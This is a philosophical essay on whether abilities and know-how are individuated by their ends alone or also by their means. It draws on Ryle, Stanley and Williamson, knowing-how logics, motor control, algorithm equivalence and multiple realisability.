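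Kittle would say that Rosa and Ben don't have to settle which circumstances are relevant, because there are many abilities to open jars. In *Abilities to do otherwise*, he argues that identifying an ability requires both a kind of action and a set of circumstances. In his example, Ann asks her brother whether their frail father, Julian, can walk. She wants to know whether Julian can walk less than 50 metres on the flat, from his bungalow to the car. Her brother, who has a steep driveway, might want to know whether Julian can walk a few metres down a slope. Julian may have one of these abilities and lack the other.

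Kittle rejects the alternative of tying each ability to one privileged set of circumstances. Someone who can jump 1.2 metres on Earth could jump about 6.8 metres on the Moon. If having the ability to jump 6.8 metres always meant being able to do it in Earth's gravity, we would have to say that this person, when on the Moon, is able to jump 6.8 metres but doesn't have the ability to.

On Kittle's view, we can say that Rosa and Ben share the ability to open jars with all their equipment to hand. If 80 per cent is good enough, only Rosa also has the ability to open them when one of her methods is unavailable. The same approach separates the two shoe-tiers if only one of them has the ability to tie a shoe with a splint on her thumb. If we describe circumstances finely enough, most differences in means will also be differences in what people can achieve in some circumstances. The ends-and-means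 criterion would add something only where two methods work and fail in all the same circumstances.

Kikkert builds on Kittle's work but thinks that holding across a wider range of circumstances, which she calls global availability, is only one of two ways an ability can be robust. The other is local control, which a person has when she would still have succeeded if things had been very slightly different. A learner driver may park with full control in an easy space but be unable to park in most others. Conversely, anyone can roll a number below six with a fair die almost anywhere, with a chance of five in six, but nobody controls the result.

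For local control, Kikkert requires success in all the very nearest possible situations, not most of them. Otherwise small risks could add up. Suppose a translator has a 1 per cent chance of getting each sentence wrong, independently of the others. She will translate a hundred-sentence text without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. If a high proportion of successes were enough, she could exercise an ability with every sentence and still need luck to translate the whole text without a mistake.

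Rosa's 60 per cent success rate with hot water could arise in either of Kikkert's two ways. Perhaps hot water always loosens certain lids, found on 60 per cent of jars, and never loosens the rest. She then has local control whenever she gets a jar of the right kind, and her other methods extend her ability to more jars. Or perhaps the outcome is a matter of chance with every jar, as with a roll of the die. Then, by Kikkert's standard, she never has local control over opening a jar with hot water, and the other two methods only improve her odds. In both cases, we would expect her to open 936 jars out of a thousand with all three methods.

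## Is knowing how to do something tied to a way of doing it?

The analyses of ability that mention a means require only some action or other. Knowing how to do something seems to involve more. The word "how" refers to a way of doing something, so a person who knows how to open a jar should know at least one way of opening it. Philosophers disagree about whether such know-how is an ability or knowledge of a fact, and the way of doing the thing plays a different role in each view.

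### Know-how as an ability

Gilbert Ryle started the modern debate with *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in which he argued against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing certain truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, he thought that you could not instantly make a stupid player clever by telling him any set of truths.

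Ryle also argued that the legend leads to a regress. People can consider a truth intelligently or stupidly. If acting intelligently always required first considering some truth intelligently, then considering that truth would require first considering another, and nobody could ever begin. One reply is that we can use knowledge without considering it. Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room may turn the knob and push, and so show that she knows this opens the door, without saying so even to herself.

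In a passage that Snowdon quotes, Ryle says that calling someone shrewd or silly attributes to him "the ability, or inability, to do certain sorts of things". Philosophers have usually taken him to mean that knowing how to do something is the same as having the ability to do it. In *Agency and Practical Abilities*, Will Small calls this a misreading. Löwenstein, in *Know-how as Competence*, takes Ryle to mean that knowing how to do something is a complex ability to do it well, guided by an understanding of what doing it well requires.

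If know-how is complex in this way, people exercise it in many different performances. Someone who knows how to tie her shoes can also tighten a loose bow, start again when a loop slips and manage with a lace that is nearly too short.

On Ryle's view, as philosophers usually read it, Millikan's two shoe-tiers both know how to tie their shoes, because both can do it. Whether they have the same know-how depends on whether they have the same ability, so we still have to decide whether abilities are identified only by what they achieve or also by how they achieve it. The complexity makes the method harder to ignore, because different methods can go wrong in different ways, and only the two-loop tier has to fix a second loop. But a follower of Ryle could say that both are good at producing a bow despite difficulties, and that this is the ability they share.

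### Knowing that something is a way to do it

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the intellectualist side in *Knowing How* (2001), starting from grammar. If Sam knows where to see a film, he knows a fact that answers the question, such as that he can see one at a certain cinema. They treated "knows how" the same way. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some way *w*, that it is a way for her to ride one. She needn't be able to describe *w*, and may think of it only as "this way".

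Someone can know of a way to do something without knowing how to do it. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, retells Stanley and Williamson's example in which Hannah, who can't ride a bike, watches John cycling and hears him say truly, "This is a way for you to ride a bike!" She now knows of a way to ride, but she doesn't know how to ride. So Stanley and Williamson added that, to know how, she must also think of the way under a "practical mode of presentation".

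They explained the idea with the example of a man who sees his own burning trousers in a mirror but takes the mirror for a window. He believes that *that man's* trousers are on fire but not that *his own* are, although the same fact would make both beliefs true. Hannah likewise has the right way of cycling in mind, but only as something she is watching.

Critics have called this notion obscure or suspected that it reintroduces know-how under another name. But it is hard to do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Ephraim Glick's in which Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool.

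Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the notion of a practical representation by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations the machine can already perform. Similarly, a person represents a task practically if she breaks it into parts she can already carry out and combines them in ways she can manage. On this account, representing a task practically entails being able to do it.

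Stanley and Williamson's formula requires knowing only *some* way to tie shoes, so "knows how to tie shoes" is true of both shoe-tiers. But one knows that wrapping is a way for her to tie her shoes, and the other knows that making two loops is a way for him to tie his. Someone could know either fact without the other. Similarly, two people can both know where to buy a newspaper even if they know of different shops.

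However, distinguishing know-how by the facts people know would draw too many distinctions between them. If Ann and Beth both use the wrapping method, Ann knows that it is a way for Ann to tie her shoes, and Beth knows that it is a way for Beth to tie hers. Those are different facts about the same method. To compare know-how by means, we have to compare the ways themselves, which requires knowing when two ways are the same. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Stanley's later book criticizes him for saying "surprisingly little about what ways are".

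### The ski instructor

Stanley and Williamson deny that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it. They give the example of a ski instructor who knows how to perform a complex stunt but can't perform it herself. In a more detailed version by John Bengson and Marc Moffett, an instructor named Pat has taught stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have competed in the Olympics, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. With Jennifer Wright, they described Pat to 190 people, and 81 per cent judged both that he knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

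The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities adapts the example to a retired instructor who is no longer physically able to ski. This is a weaker case against Ryle, because someone who ties know-how to ability could reply that know-how requires having had the ability at some time. That reply doesn't work for Pat, who never had the ability.

Barker argues that Pat doesn't satisfy Stanley and Williamson's own formula. It requires him to know of a way *for him* to do the stunts, but his success as a teacher shows only that he knows ways for his students to do them. If arthritis prevents him from doing them, he knows at most a way he could do them without arthritis. In her view, he knows how *one* does the stunts, much as she knows how one makes an espresso on a professional machine, though she shouldn't be allowed to use one.

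Bengson and Moffett had tried to block this reply by contrasting Pat with Albert, a scientist who doesn't ski but has learned which muscles a skier must contract. They think Pat knows how to do the stunts, because what Pat knows could guide somebody in doing them, while Albert knows only how one does them. Barker answers that what Albert knows could guide somebody too.

*Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* (Boylan 2024) gives a better contrast. Alice and Billie are both perfect ski instructors who can't ski. Alice can't carry out the movements she teaches. Billie has such an unusual physique that she would slip and fall even if she carried them out. Boylan says Alice knows how to ski, at least in one sense, while Billie knows only how one skis.

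His contrast separates whether a way of doing something would work for a person from whether that person can carry it out, two questions that Pat's case combines. Alice has a way of skiing that would work for her, but she can't carry it out. If that is enough for her to know how to ski, she can know a way that suits her without having the power to use it.

Hornsby gives a simpler example that doesn't involve teaching. A woman knows how to do fifty press-ups in a row, because she knows how to do one, then another, and how to count to fifty. This method would work, but she has never had the stamina to carry it out. Hornsby suggests that know-how gives someone an ability only if they also have the more basic abilities that the method requires. Knowing where the switch is enables Ann to turn on the light only if she can also move her finger.

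### Can the ability survive an injury?

Those who want to keep know-how tied to ability often reply that the instructor would still succeed in the right circumstances. This idea comes from Katherine Hawley. As presented in Ludușan's *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success* (2020), it holds that a person knows how to do something only if she would succeed if she tried under normal conditions. The retired instructor may meet this requirement, if normal conditions include healthy knees. Pat's case is harder because, as Ludușan says, there is nothing abnormal about his condition.

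Hawley also suggests that "getting upstairs" covers a family of tasks, such as getting upstairs in the dark, in high heels or with a broken leg. Someone can know how to do one of these and not another. On this approach, an injured person may still know how to get upstairs uninjured, though she has no power to do that today.

This separates know-how from what someone can do now but, like the conditional analysis of ability, it doesn't specify the way of doing it that the person knows. In one of Hawley's examples, Susie believes she can annoy Joe by smoking, but he is actually annoyed by the way she taps the cigarette box whenever she smokes. Susie would succeed if she tried to annoy Joe, but she is wrong about how she does it. Hawley therefore requires "warrant" as well as success, by analogy with the justification that turns a true belief into knowledge. So being wrong about the means can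 still count against someone's know-how, even though the success condition doesn't mention means.

In *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012), Glick defends a qualified version of the view that know-how is ability by distinguishing two sorts of ability. Boylan describes them as internal, which depends only on a person's make-up, and external, which also depends on her surroundings. A tennis player without a racquet has only the internal ability to serve. But the distinction doesn't separate the method she knows from her physical power to carry it out, since both are internal to her.

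Appealing to internal ability is less helpful with injuries. Boylan imagines that the pianist and composer Rachmaninov permanently damages the little finger of his right hand and can no longer play his Third Piano Concerto as he used to. He has lost part of his own make-up, so he lacks even the internal ability. Appealing to normal circumstances isn't a general solution either. Boylan's gymnast Frederica invents a double back salto while a drug is making her exceptionally strong, then stops taking the drug for her health. She still knows how to do the salto, but she can't do it in the circumstances that are normal for her.

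Barker accepts that a pianist who has lost her hands keeps the general ability to play the piano with hands but can't exercise it. Her evidence is that the pianist could play again if her hands were miraculously restored. This preserves the link between know-how and ability. But if the ability to play the piano can survive the loss of both hands, it consists of little more than knowing the way to play.

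### Rachmaninov's four fingers

Boylan thinks "knows how" has two readings, only one of which entails ability. After the injury, it seems true that Rachmaninov knows how to play the concerto. But suppose he has a tour in a month. He has mastered some of his Preludes with four fingers, but he is still trying to work out how to play the concerto's hard passages. It now sounds right to say that he knows how to play only those Preludes. If he manages the concerto after many months of practice, we could say he has *relearned* how to play it.

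On Boylan's account, S knows how to do A if and only if, for some B, S knows that she can do A by doing B. "Knows how" has two readings because we can interpret "can" with all the facts of S's situation held fixed, including any injury, or with some of them set aside. "Knows where" works the same way. If a stranger asks you at midnight where to buy a newspaper, and all the shops you know of are shut, you can truly answer either that you don't know or that you do know but the shops are shut.

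If we read "can" with all the facts held fixed, know-how entails ability, because S can't know that she can do A by doing B unless she can. If we set the injury aside, S can know how to do A without being able to do it now. On both readings, S must know of some way B of doing A. Boylan's account therefore separates knowing a way from having the power to use it more clearly than Hawley's or Glick's does.

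His example also bears on whether know-how stays the same when the means change. Rachmaninov used to play the passages with five fingers and now plays them with four. By the ends-only criterion, he has recovered know-how he had before, while by the ends-and-means criterion, he has learned something for the first time. The word "relearned" suggests recovery, but it is weak evidence, because someone who remarries need not marry the same person. It may imply only that "he knows how to play the concerto" was once true, then false, and is now true again.

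### Choosing among ways

A person can know several ways of doing something and still be bad at choosing between them. The woman who always tries to wrap her laces, even when a splint makes wrapping impossible, knows the two-loop method but doesn't use it when she needs it.

On Ellen Fridland's account of skill, the woman lacks strategic control, which is skilled people's ability to "modify, adjust and adapt their practical intentions" to suit their overall goals (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). With it, she would notice the splint, give up wrapping and make two loops. She would still aim to tie a bow, but would change her intentions about how to tie it.

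If skill includes this kind of control, it can't consist of a single method. A list of methods wouldn't be enough either, since the woman with the splint has the same list whether or not she switches. That favours describing a skill by what it achieves. But the control consists in choosing between methods, so someone who knows only one has less to choose from. This fits Ryle's remark that people can know *in part* how to do something, which he thought was never true of knowing a fact. For example, someone can come to know better how to tie a shoe by learning a second method and when to use it.

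### One lock and two possible codes

Logicians have given a more exact account of the sense in which know-how requires a way. In Yanjing Wang's *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015), a plan is a finite sequence of actions, and Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to bring about φ given ψ. As *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) sets it out, the formula is true if and only if there is a plan that meets two conditions in every situation where ψ holds:

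- The agent can always carry the plan through to the end, so that no action in it ever leaves her unable to perform the next one.
- Every way of carrying it out ends in a situation where φ holds.

The claim is that the same plan works in every ψ-situation. This is much stronger than the claim that each ψ-situation has some plan that works, since that plan could differ from one situation to the next.

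Suppose Clara is standing at a lock whose code is either A or B, and she doesn't know which. A wrong code will jam the lock for good.

| | The code is A | The code is B |
|---|---|---|
| Clara enters A | The lock opens | The lock jams |
| Clara enters B | The lock jams | The lock opens |

Entering A opens the lock if the code is A, and entering B opens it if the code is B, but no single plan works in both situations. A longer plan doesn't help, because the lock won't accept a second code. So Clara doesn't know how to open it. If the code is A, she is able to open the lock in the objective sense, because entering A would open it, but she has no way of telling that A is the right code.

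Wang's formula covers every situation that satisfies the precondition ψ, regardless of what the agent knows or can tell apart. The formula fits the lock example because "the code is A or B" is exactly what Clara knows about the code. If the precondition were "the code is A", the formula would be true even though Clara couldn't tell that the precondition held.

Now suppose the lock allows two attempts, and entering another code after it has opened does no harm. "Enter A, then enter B" works in both situations, so Clara knows how to open the lock. If the keypad stops working as soon as the lock opens, the same plan fails the first condition, because when the code is A she can't perform the second step. That seems too strict, since any sensible person would stop once the lock was open. But a plan in this logic is a fixed sequence with no "if" in it. Rosa's procedure for opening jars, trying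 each method until the lid moves, isn't such a plan either.

The result also depends on what we count as one action. "Enter the correct code" would open the lock in both situations, even with a single attempt, so if we counted it as an action, Clara would know how to open the lock after all. We have to exclude it because she couldn't follow that instruction. But if somebody had written the code on a card beside the lock, she could follow the instruction "enter the code on the card", and that single plan would work whichever code it was.

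A plan may also exist that the agent can't pick out. *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics* (2021) therefore proposes models that specify both the actions available to an agent and the plans she can't tell apart. For example, a child may know that she must wrap one lace around the loop but be unable to tell wrapping it forwards from wrapping it backwards. If only one direction gives a bow that holds, a working plan exists, but she can't rely on following it.

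We can accept these logics without siding with Stanley and Williamson. Wang points out that his truth condition doesn't explicitly mention knowing *that* anything is the case. A follower of Ryle can accept that Clara needs one plan for both codes and describe having that plan as an ability.

Either way, we can report know-how by naming only its end, even though the know-how we report includes a means. If Dora also knows that the code is A or B but plans to try B first, the same formula is true of both women on the version of the lock that allows two attempts and does no harm after opening. The formula describes where they start and what they can bring about, but not which plan they have. So two people can both know how to do something, and that doesn't settle whether they have the same know-how. Clara and Dora can each truthfully say that they know how to open the lock, but they would write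 different instructions for somebody else.

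## How many means can one end have?

Clara and Dora have only two codes to choose between, so we can easily list their plans for opening the lock. Most ends have more possible means. The number depends on how much the end requires and how finely we tell means apart.

### Reaching for a cup

Imagine an arm that moves only in the plane of a tabletop. It has an upper arm of 30 cm, a forearm of 25 cm and a hand of 15 cm, with joints at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. Three joint angles specify its posture, but only two coordinates are needed to specify where the fingertip is on the table.

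Suppose the fingertip has to touch a cup 50 cm from the shoulder. The wrist can be anywhere on a circle of radius 15 cm around the cup, as long as it is within 55 cm of the shoulder, which is as far as the upper arm and forearm reach. Since this allows a continuous range of wrist positions, the fingertip can touch the cup in infinitely many postures.

Now suppose the hand must also point straight away from the shoulder. The wrist must then be 35 cm from the shoulder, on the line to the cup. The upper arm, the forearm and the line from shoulder to wrist form a triangle with sides of 30, 25 and 35 cm. The triangle can lie on either side of that line, so the elbow can bend left or right. The added requirement therefore reduces infinitely many postures to two, or to one if the elbow bends only one way, as human elbows do. A cup 70 cm away can be reached in only one posture, with the arm fully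 stretched, even without this requirement.

But the arm can reach the same posture along many paths and at many speeds. *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* also points out that where several muscles cross a joint, infinitely many combinations of muscle force turn it equally strongly. So there is either one way to touch the furthest cup or infinitely many, depending on whether we tell means apart by posture or by muscle force.

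Real bodies have much more freedom than this. According to *Carry-over coarticulation in joint angles*, the human arm has ten degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, while moving an object around in space needs only three. Controlling which way the object faces generally takes three more, which still leaves four to spare. The whole body has about 600 muscles and roughly 100 degrees of freedom, according to *Coordinative structures as scale-free networks*. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked how the nervous system organises so many parts to achieve a particular goal, a question movement scientists call the degrees-of-freedom problem.

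Bernstein observed that when a blacksmith swings a hammer, the hammer's path varies less from blow to blow than his body's postures do. *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance* notes problems with his original report. But later researchers have pursued the same idea, hypothesizing that joint angles vary mainly in combinations that leave the hand where it should be.

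A blacksmith's joint angles differ with almost every blow. If each difference counted as a different means, the blacksmith would exercise a new ability almost every time, so anyone who identifies abilities by both ends and means has to ignore some differences.

*Clarifying the Biomechanical Concept of Coordination* explains that Mark Latash and his colleagues think the nervous system provides a whole family of movement combinations that are accurate enough, rather than computing a single best solution. They therefore call the extra degrees of freedom "abundance" instead of "redundancy". We could treat this family as the blacksmith's means. Two blacksmiths would then use the same means if they drew on the same family, though we would have to watch many blows to find out whether they did.

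### Sails and oars

Biologists call it "degeneracy" when structurally different elements do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that it is widespread in living things. Their examples, as *Multistability and metastability* summarises them, range from the genetic code to communication, where people can convey one message in an almost endless number of ways. In the genetic code, six triplets of DNA letters all stand for the amino acid leucine. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two computer models of a neural circuit, based on work by Eve Marder, that produce the same firing pattern although their ion channels and synapses have quite different properties.

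Some of these are differences in realisers, not in means. For example, the two circuits differ in the properties of their parts, but an animal with either could make the same movements in the same order. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives a clearer example of different means, a boat with sails and oars. It contrasts this with a boat that has two engines of the same kind, which is merely redundant.

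Making an end more demanding can rule out one means and leave another. According to *Networked buffering*, degenerate parts behave alike in some conditions but not in all. Sails and oars will both get a boat across a lake on a breezy day, but only oars will do it in a flat calm. If the end is to cross in any weather, sails alone are not a means to it. Two identical engines, by contrast, work and fail in the same conditions, so such a requirement rules out both or neither.

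### Adding the numbers from 1 to 100

One way to sum the numbers from 1 to 100 is to add them one at a time, which takes 99 additions. Another is the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 after one addition, one multiplication and one division. The formula works because 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and so on through fifty pairs.

David Marr offered a way to describe what these calculations share and where they differ. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps take it from one to the other. The implementation level covers what physical device carries out those steps.

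| Marr's level | Corresponds to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | End | The sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 |
| Algorithmic | Means | 99 additions, or the formula |
| Implementation | Realiser | A brain, or the circuits of a calculator |

Ends and means don't match Marr's computational and algorithmic levels exactly. His computational level includes why a result is the right thing to compute, whereas an end is just the result. His algorithmic level includes the notation as well as the steps. Adding in Roman numerals takes different steps from adding in Arabic numerals, so a change of notation can be a change of means even when the person follows the same formula.

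Every computable function has infinitely many programs. Given one program, we can make another for the same function by adding an instruction that does nothing useful, such as adding zero to a number, and we can repeat this as often as we like. Logicians call the general version of this fact the padding lemma.

But nobody would call the padded program a new method. In *A metric on programs computing the same function*, Doubrovinski (2025) considers two obvious ways to decide whether programs are the same and finds neither satisfactory. Counting all programs for a function as the same ignores the difference between an efficient method and a brute-force search. If we instead require identical text, adding a comment creates a new program. We want a standard between these two, which is roughly what people have in mind when they say two programs use the same algorithm.

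### When do two programs use the same algorithm?

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of this intermediate notion, though he suspected it was "pie in the sky". *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that he was right, because no single equivalence relation on programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. Suppose the numbers are 48 and 18. In the subtraction version, we subtract the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. This gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. In the division version, we divide the larger number by the smaller and replace the larger with the remainder, until nothing remains. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by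 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is again 6.

There are good reasons to call these different algorithms. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned to divide can use it. But mathematicians call both Euclid's algorithm. They usually present the division version under that name, although Euclid described something closer to the subtraction version.

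The answer can also depend on what somebody wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program has to work on the output of another. We could run the first program and store its whole output for the second to use, or store nothing and rerun the first program whenever the second needs another character. Storing the output is fast but may need a lot of memory, while rerunning the program is slow but needs little. Blass and colleagues say that we should treat these as different algorithms when time and memory are strictly limited, but might see the difference as a detail otherwise.

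Even one person with one purpose may not have a consistent standard for when two algorithms are the same. If A is the same algorithm as B, and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting each paper in its place, and then merging the stacks in pairs. If each stack held a single paper, this would be mergesort, and if all the papers were in one stack, it would be insertion sort. We can get from one to the other by changing the size of the stacks a little at a time, and no single change seems to give a new algorithm, yet mergesort and insertion sort are clearly different.

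Blass and colleagues compare this to the old puzzle about baldness, where losing one hair never seems to make a man bald. We can still tell a bald man from a hairy one without a precise boundary, and we can tell mergesort from insertion sort in the same way. So the argument counts against a precise relation that fits all our judgements, but not against distinguishing means.

The chain of small changes also requires a fixed number of papers. Blass and colleagues point out that if the number isn't fixed, increasing the stack size from one never reaches insertion sort. We could then draw a precise line based on how the work grows. Doubling a large pile of papers slightly more than doubles the work if the stacks stay the same size, and roughly quadruples it if the number of stacks stays the same. But this line would group mergesort with every other method whose work grows at the same rate, including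 some that never merge anything.

### Sameness for a purpose

Blass and colleagues conclude that any useful notion of sameness will suit some purposes and not others. Noson Yanofsky, whose definition they criticise, largely agrees. His *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2010) defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are essentially the same. Two programs might be essentially the same if, for example, they carry out two unrelated tasks in opposite orders. Yanofsky says that deciding which programs are essentially the same is subjective, and he allows different standards for different purposes.

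In *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, Yanofsky (2010) replied to their criticism by studying many possible relations for when two programs count as the same algorithm. These range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm, which is the ends-only criterion applied to programs. Under each relation in between, some programs can be swapped for others without changing the algorithm, and Yanofsky uses these swaps to compare the relations.

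Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, also replace the single relation with a family of relations, each of which captures sameness of algorithm to some degree. They show that two programs may take the same steps on every input and still not be the same algorithm. Suppose one program checks whether its input satisfies a certain logical formula, and writes ones if it does and zeros if it doesn't. A second program makes the same checks but writes zeros either way. If no input can satisfy the formula, the two programs always take the same steps. Bergstra and Middelburg still find it inconceivable that anyone would call them the same algorithm, because only the first makes separate provision for an input that satisfies the formula, even though no such input exists.

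This example is awkward for the ends-and-means criterion. If means are the steps a system actually takes, the two programs use the same means. If means also include what the system would have done in other cases, the programs use different means, and we would have to examine those other cases before saying that two people use the same means.

Other replies drop the requirement that sameness be an equivalence relation. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, notes that every program that carries out the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also carries out the division version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is false because there are other ways to find remainders. So the two versions are neither identical nor entirely separate. Ways of tying a shoelace are related in the same way, since wrapping the lace clockwise is only one way to use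 the wrapping method.

Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs. A chain of rewritings turns one program into another, and each rewriting follows a rule that never changes what any program computes. The distance is the complexity of the most complicated rule in the chain, using the chain that makes this complexity lowest. Renaming a variable therefore moves a program only a short distance. But for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no program can calculate these distances even roughly.

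In a narrow field, a relation can be much easier to use. Many optimisation algorithms look for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly querying it for information, such as its slope at some point. *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms* (2021) calls two of these algorithms shift-equivalent if, with suitable starting values, their sequences of queries match once we ignore some initial queries. *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms* (2025) gives an efficient test for this, which compares the algorithms' formulas and then solves a set of linear equations. Equivalent algorithms can still differ in speed, memory use and how badly rounding errors affect them. Someone checking whether a newly published method is really new can ignore those differences, but they matter to someone who has to run it on a small device.

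The ends-and-means criterion is therefore incomplete until we say how to compare means. Once we choose a comparison that suits our purpose, the criterion can give definite answers. Someone with a different purpose can get different answers without either of us being wrong.

### Making the end more demanding

An end may seem to have many means only because we have described it too loosely. If we also specified how fast the result must come, over what range of cases and with what mistakes, perhaps only one means would remain. The ends-only criterion would then already make every distinction we wanted.

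Requiring success on a wider range of cases does rule out some means. Someone who has to add only the numbers from 1 to 100 can remember that the answer is 5,050. If she must add the numbers from 1 to n for every n, memory won't be enough, but the formula n(n+1)/2 and repeated addition will both work.

A time limit rules out more means. Adding the numbers up to a million one at a time takes 999,999 additions. A person who did one every second without a break would need more than eleven days, so she would have to use the formula to finish within a minute. But a computer can do a million additions in well under a second, so the means that a time limit excludes depend on the realiser. If we require an exact time rather than a maximum, a slow method and a fast one can both meet the requirement, because a system can use the formula and then wait.

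Mistakes aren't normally part of anyone's end, but we might require them of a program that is supposed to imitate a pupil. Suppose the pupil is asked to add the numbers from 1 to n, and her answer is always too low by exactly n, so that she gives 4,950 for the numbers up to 100. She may be adding the numbers one by one and stopping just before the last, or she may have misremembered the formula as n(n − 1)/2. Both methods give the same wrong answer for every n, so we couldn't tell which she was using even from a complete record of her answers.

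Mathematicians have set a stricter test by limiting the number of multiplications in a calculation. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, which are square grids of four numbers, takes eight multiplications of one number by another. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, the minimum, by adding and subtracting some of the numbers first. *A Normal Form for Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2022) cites a proof by de Groote that Strassen's method is the only one with seven, apart from variants produced from it by certain standard transformations. This demanding end therefore has a single means if we ignore the variants. If we count them, there are at least 5,040 means, because the seven multiplications can be put in that many orders.

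By contrast, there are infinitely many ways to multiply 3 × 3 matrices with 23 multiplications, as there were for the arm. The usual method takes 27, and no known method takes fewer than 23. Heule, Kauers and Seidl (2019), in *New ways to multiply 3 × 3-matrices*, added more than 13,000 methods with 23 multiplications, none of which is a variant of another, and showed that the methods form a continuous family with at least 17 dimensions.

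*So Many Ways to Multiply 3 × 3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) brings the number of known methods that aren't variants of one another to at least 78,634. The number is this high even though the limit of 23 multiplications is strict. A method also multiplies the entries by fixed coefficients before it combines them, and 23 is the smallest possible number of multiplications for methods whose coefficients are all whole numbers. Of the 62,029 methods in Perminov's own collection, 43,715 have only whole-number coefficients.

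We could also limit the number of additions. Laderman's method, an early one with 23 multiplications, needs at least 62 additions in any known form, while some others need only 55. A limit of 60 would exclude Laderman's method, unless someone finds a way to do it with 60 or fewer. Each new limit may exclude more methods, but nothing guarantees that exactly one will remain, and a limit that is too strict will leave none.

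We can always limit an end to one means by making the steps part of the end, as the teacher does when she insists on the two-loop method. But then we have to mention the means to describe the end.

Details of someone's performance can still be good evidence of the means she used. If a child takes steadily longer to find the sum as n goes up, she is probably adding the numbers one by one, since hardly any child who knew the formula would deliberately delay her answer. The evidence would be weaker if her teacher had forbidden the formula, because she might then delay her answer to hide that she had used it.

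## Does a different mechanism make a different ability?

A woman who relearns the wrapping method after a stroke, and now relies on other regions of her brain, has the same ability as before by both of Millikan's criteria, because neither mentions what physically realises an ability. A neurologist might still say that she lost one ability and gained another that looks just like it. Philosophers have debated multiple realisability mostly in connection with the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes this as the claim that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind.

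### Hunger in an octopus

Putnam gave the argument its best-known form in 1967, in *The Nature of Mental States*. He was attacking the view that pain and other mental states are physical and chemical states of the brain. To defend that view, someone would have to find a brain state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Because the view covers every mental state, a single failure would refute it. If hunger goes with one physical state in mammals and a different one in octopuses, then it can't be identical with either.

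Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was such a case, because of how we recognise hunger and thirst. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to look for something to drink and stopped when it had drunk enough. So all thirsty animals are roughly alike in how their thirst relates to what they sense and do, but nothing comparable guarantees that their brains are alike.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to other sciences. Gresham's law is the economists' rule that bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins they trust least and hoard the rest. It applies to monetary exchanges, and these can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a list of unrelated items. Fodor thought psychology might be similar, and that the nervous system may achieve "a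 given psychological end by a wide variety of neurological means". (These neurological means are realisers, not steps that a person takes.)

If Putnam and Fodor are right, a science can group things by what they do and ignore what they are made of. That is a reason not to distinguish abilities by their realisers. But it doesn't favour the ends-only criterion over the ends-and-means criterion, because the same procedure can also have different realisers.

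Imagine a lamp with one button and a control that has two states. The lamp is lit in one state and unlit in the other, and each press switches between them. A second lamp also has one button, but its control has four states. Each press moves the control to the next state, and a press in the fourth returns it to the first. This lamp is lit in the first and third states. If both lamps start unlit, they will match whenever we have pressed their buttons the same number of times. We could build either control from cogs or from transistors, which gives four devices.

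| What has to be the same | Number of abilities among the four devices |
|---|---|
| The end | One |
| The end and the steps | Two |
| The end, the steps and the realiser | Four |

Putnam's own theory includes what happens between input and output. He proposed that pain is a functional state. A table defines such a state by giving, for each inner state and input, the probability of each next state and output. He rejected the simpler view that pain is just a disposition to behave in a certain way. Suppose a surgeon cuts all the motor nerves of two animals, and also cuts the pain fibres of one. Neither animal can now do anything, so they have the same dispositions to behave, but only the one with intact pain fibres can feel pain.

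Putnam also allowed that one system can realise several tables at once. The four-state control also realises the two-state table if we treat its first and third states as one state and its second and fourth as another. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, find this worrying, because whether something is multiply realised is supposed to depend on the world and not just on how we describe it. They suspect that many philosophers find multiple realisation obvious because they are thinking of programs that run on different machines. But leaving physical details out of a description doesn't show that the thing described has several realisers. For example, physicists leave out many details when they describe how balls speed up on a slope, but we don't conclude from this that rolling is multiply realised.

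### Jade
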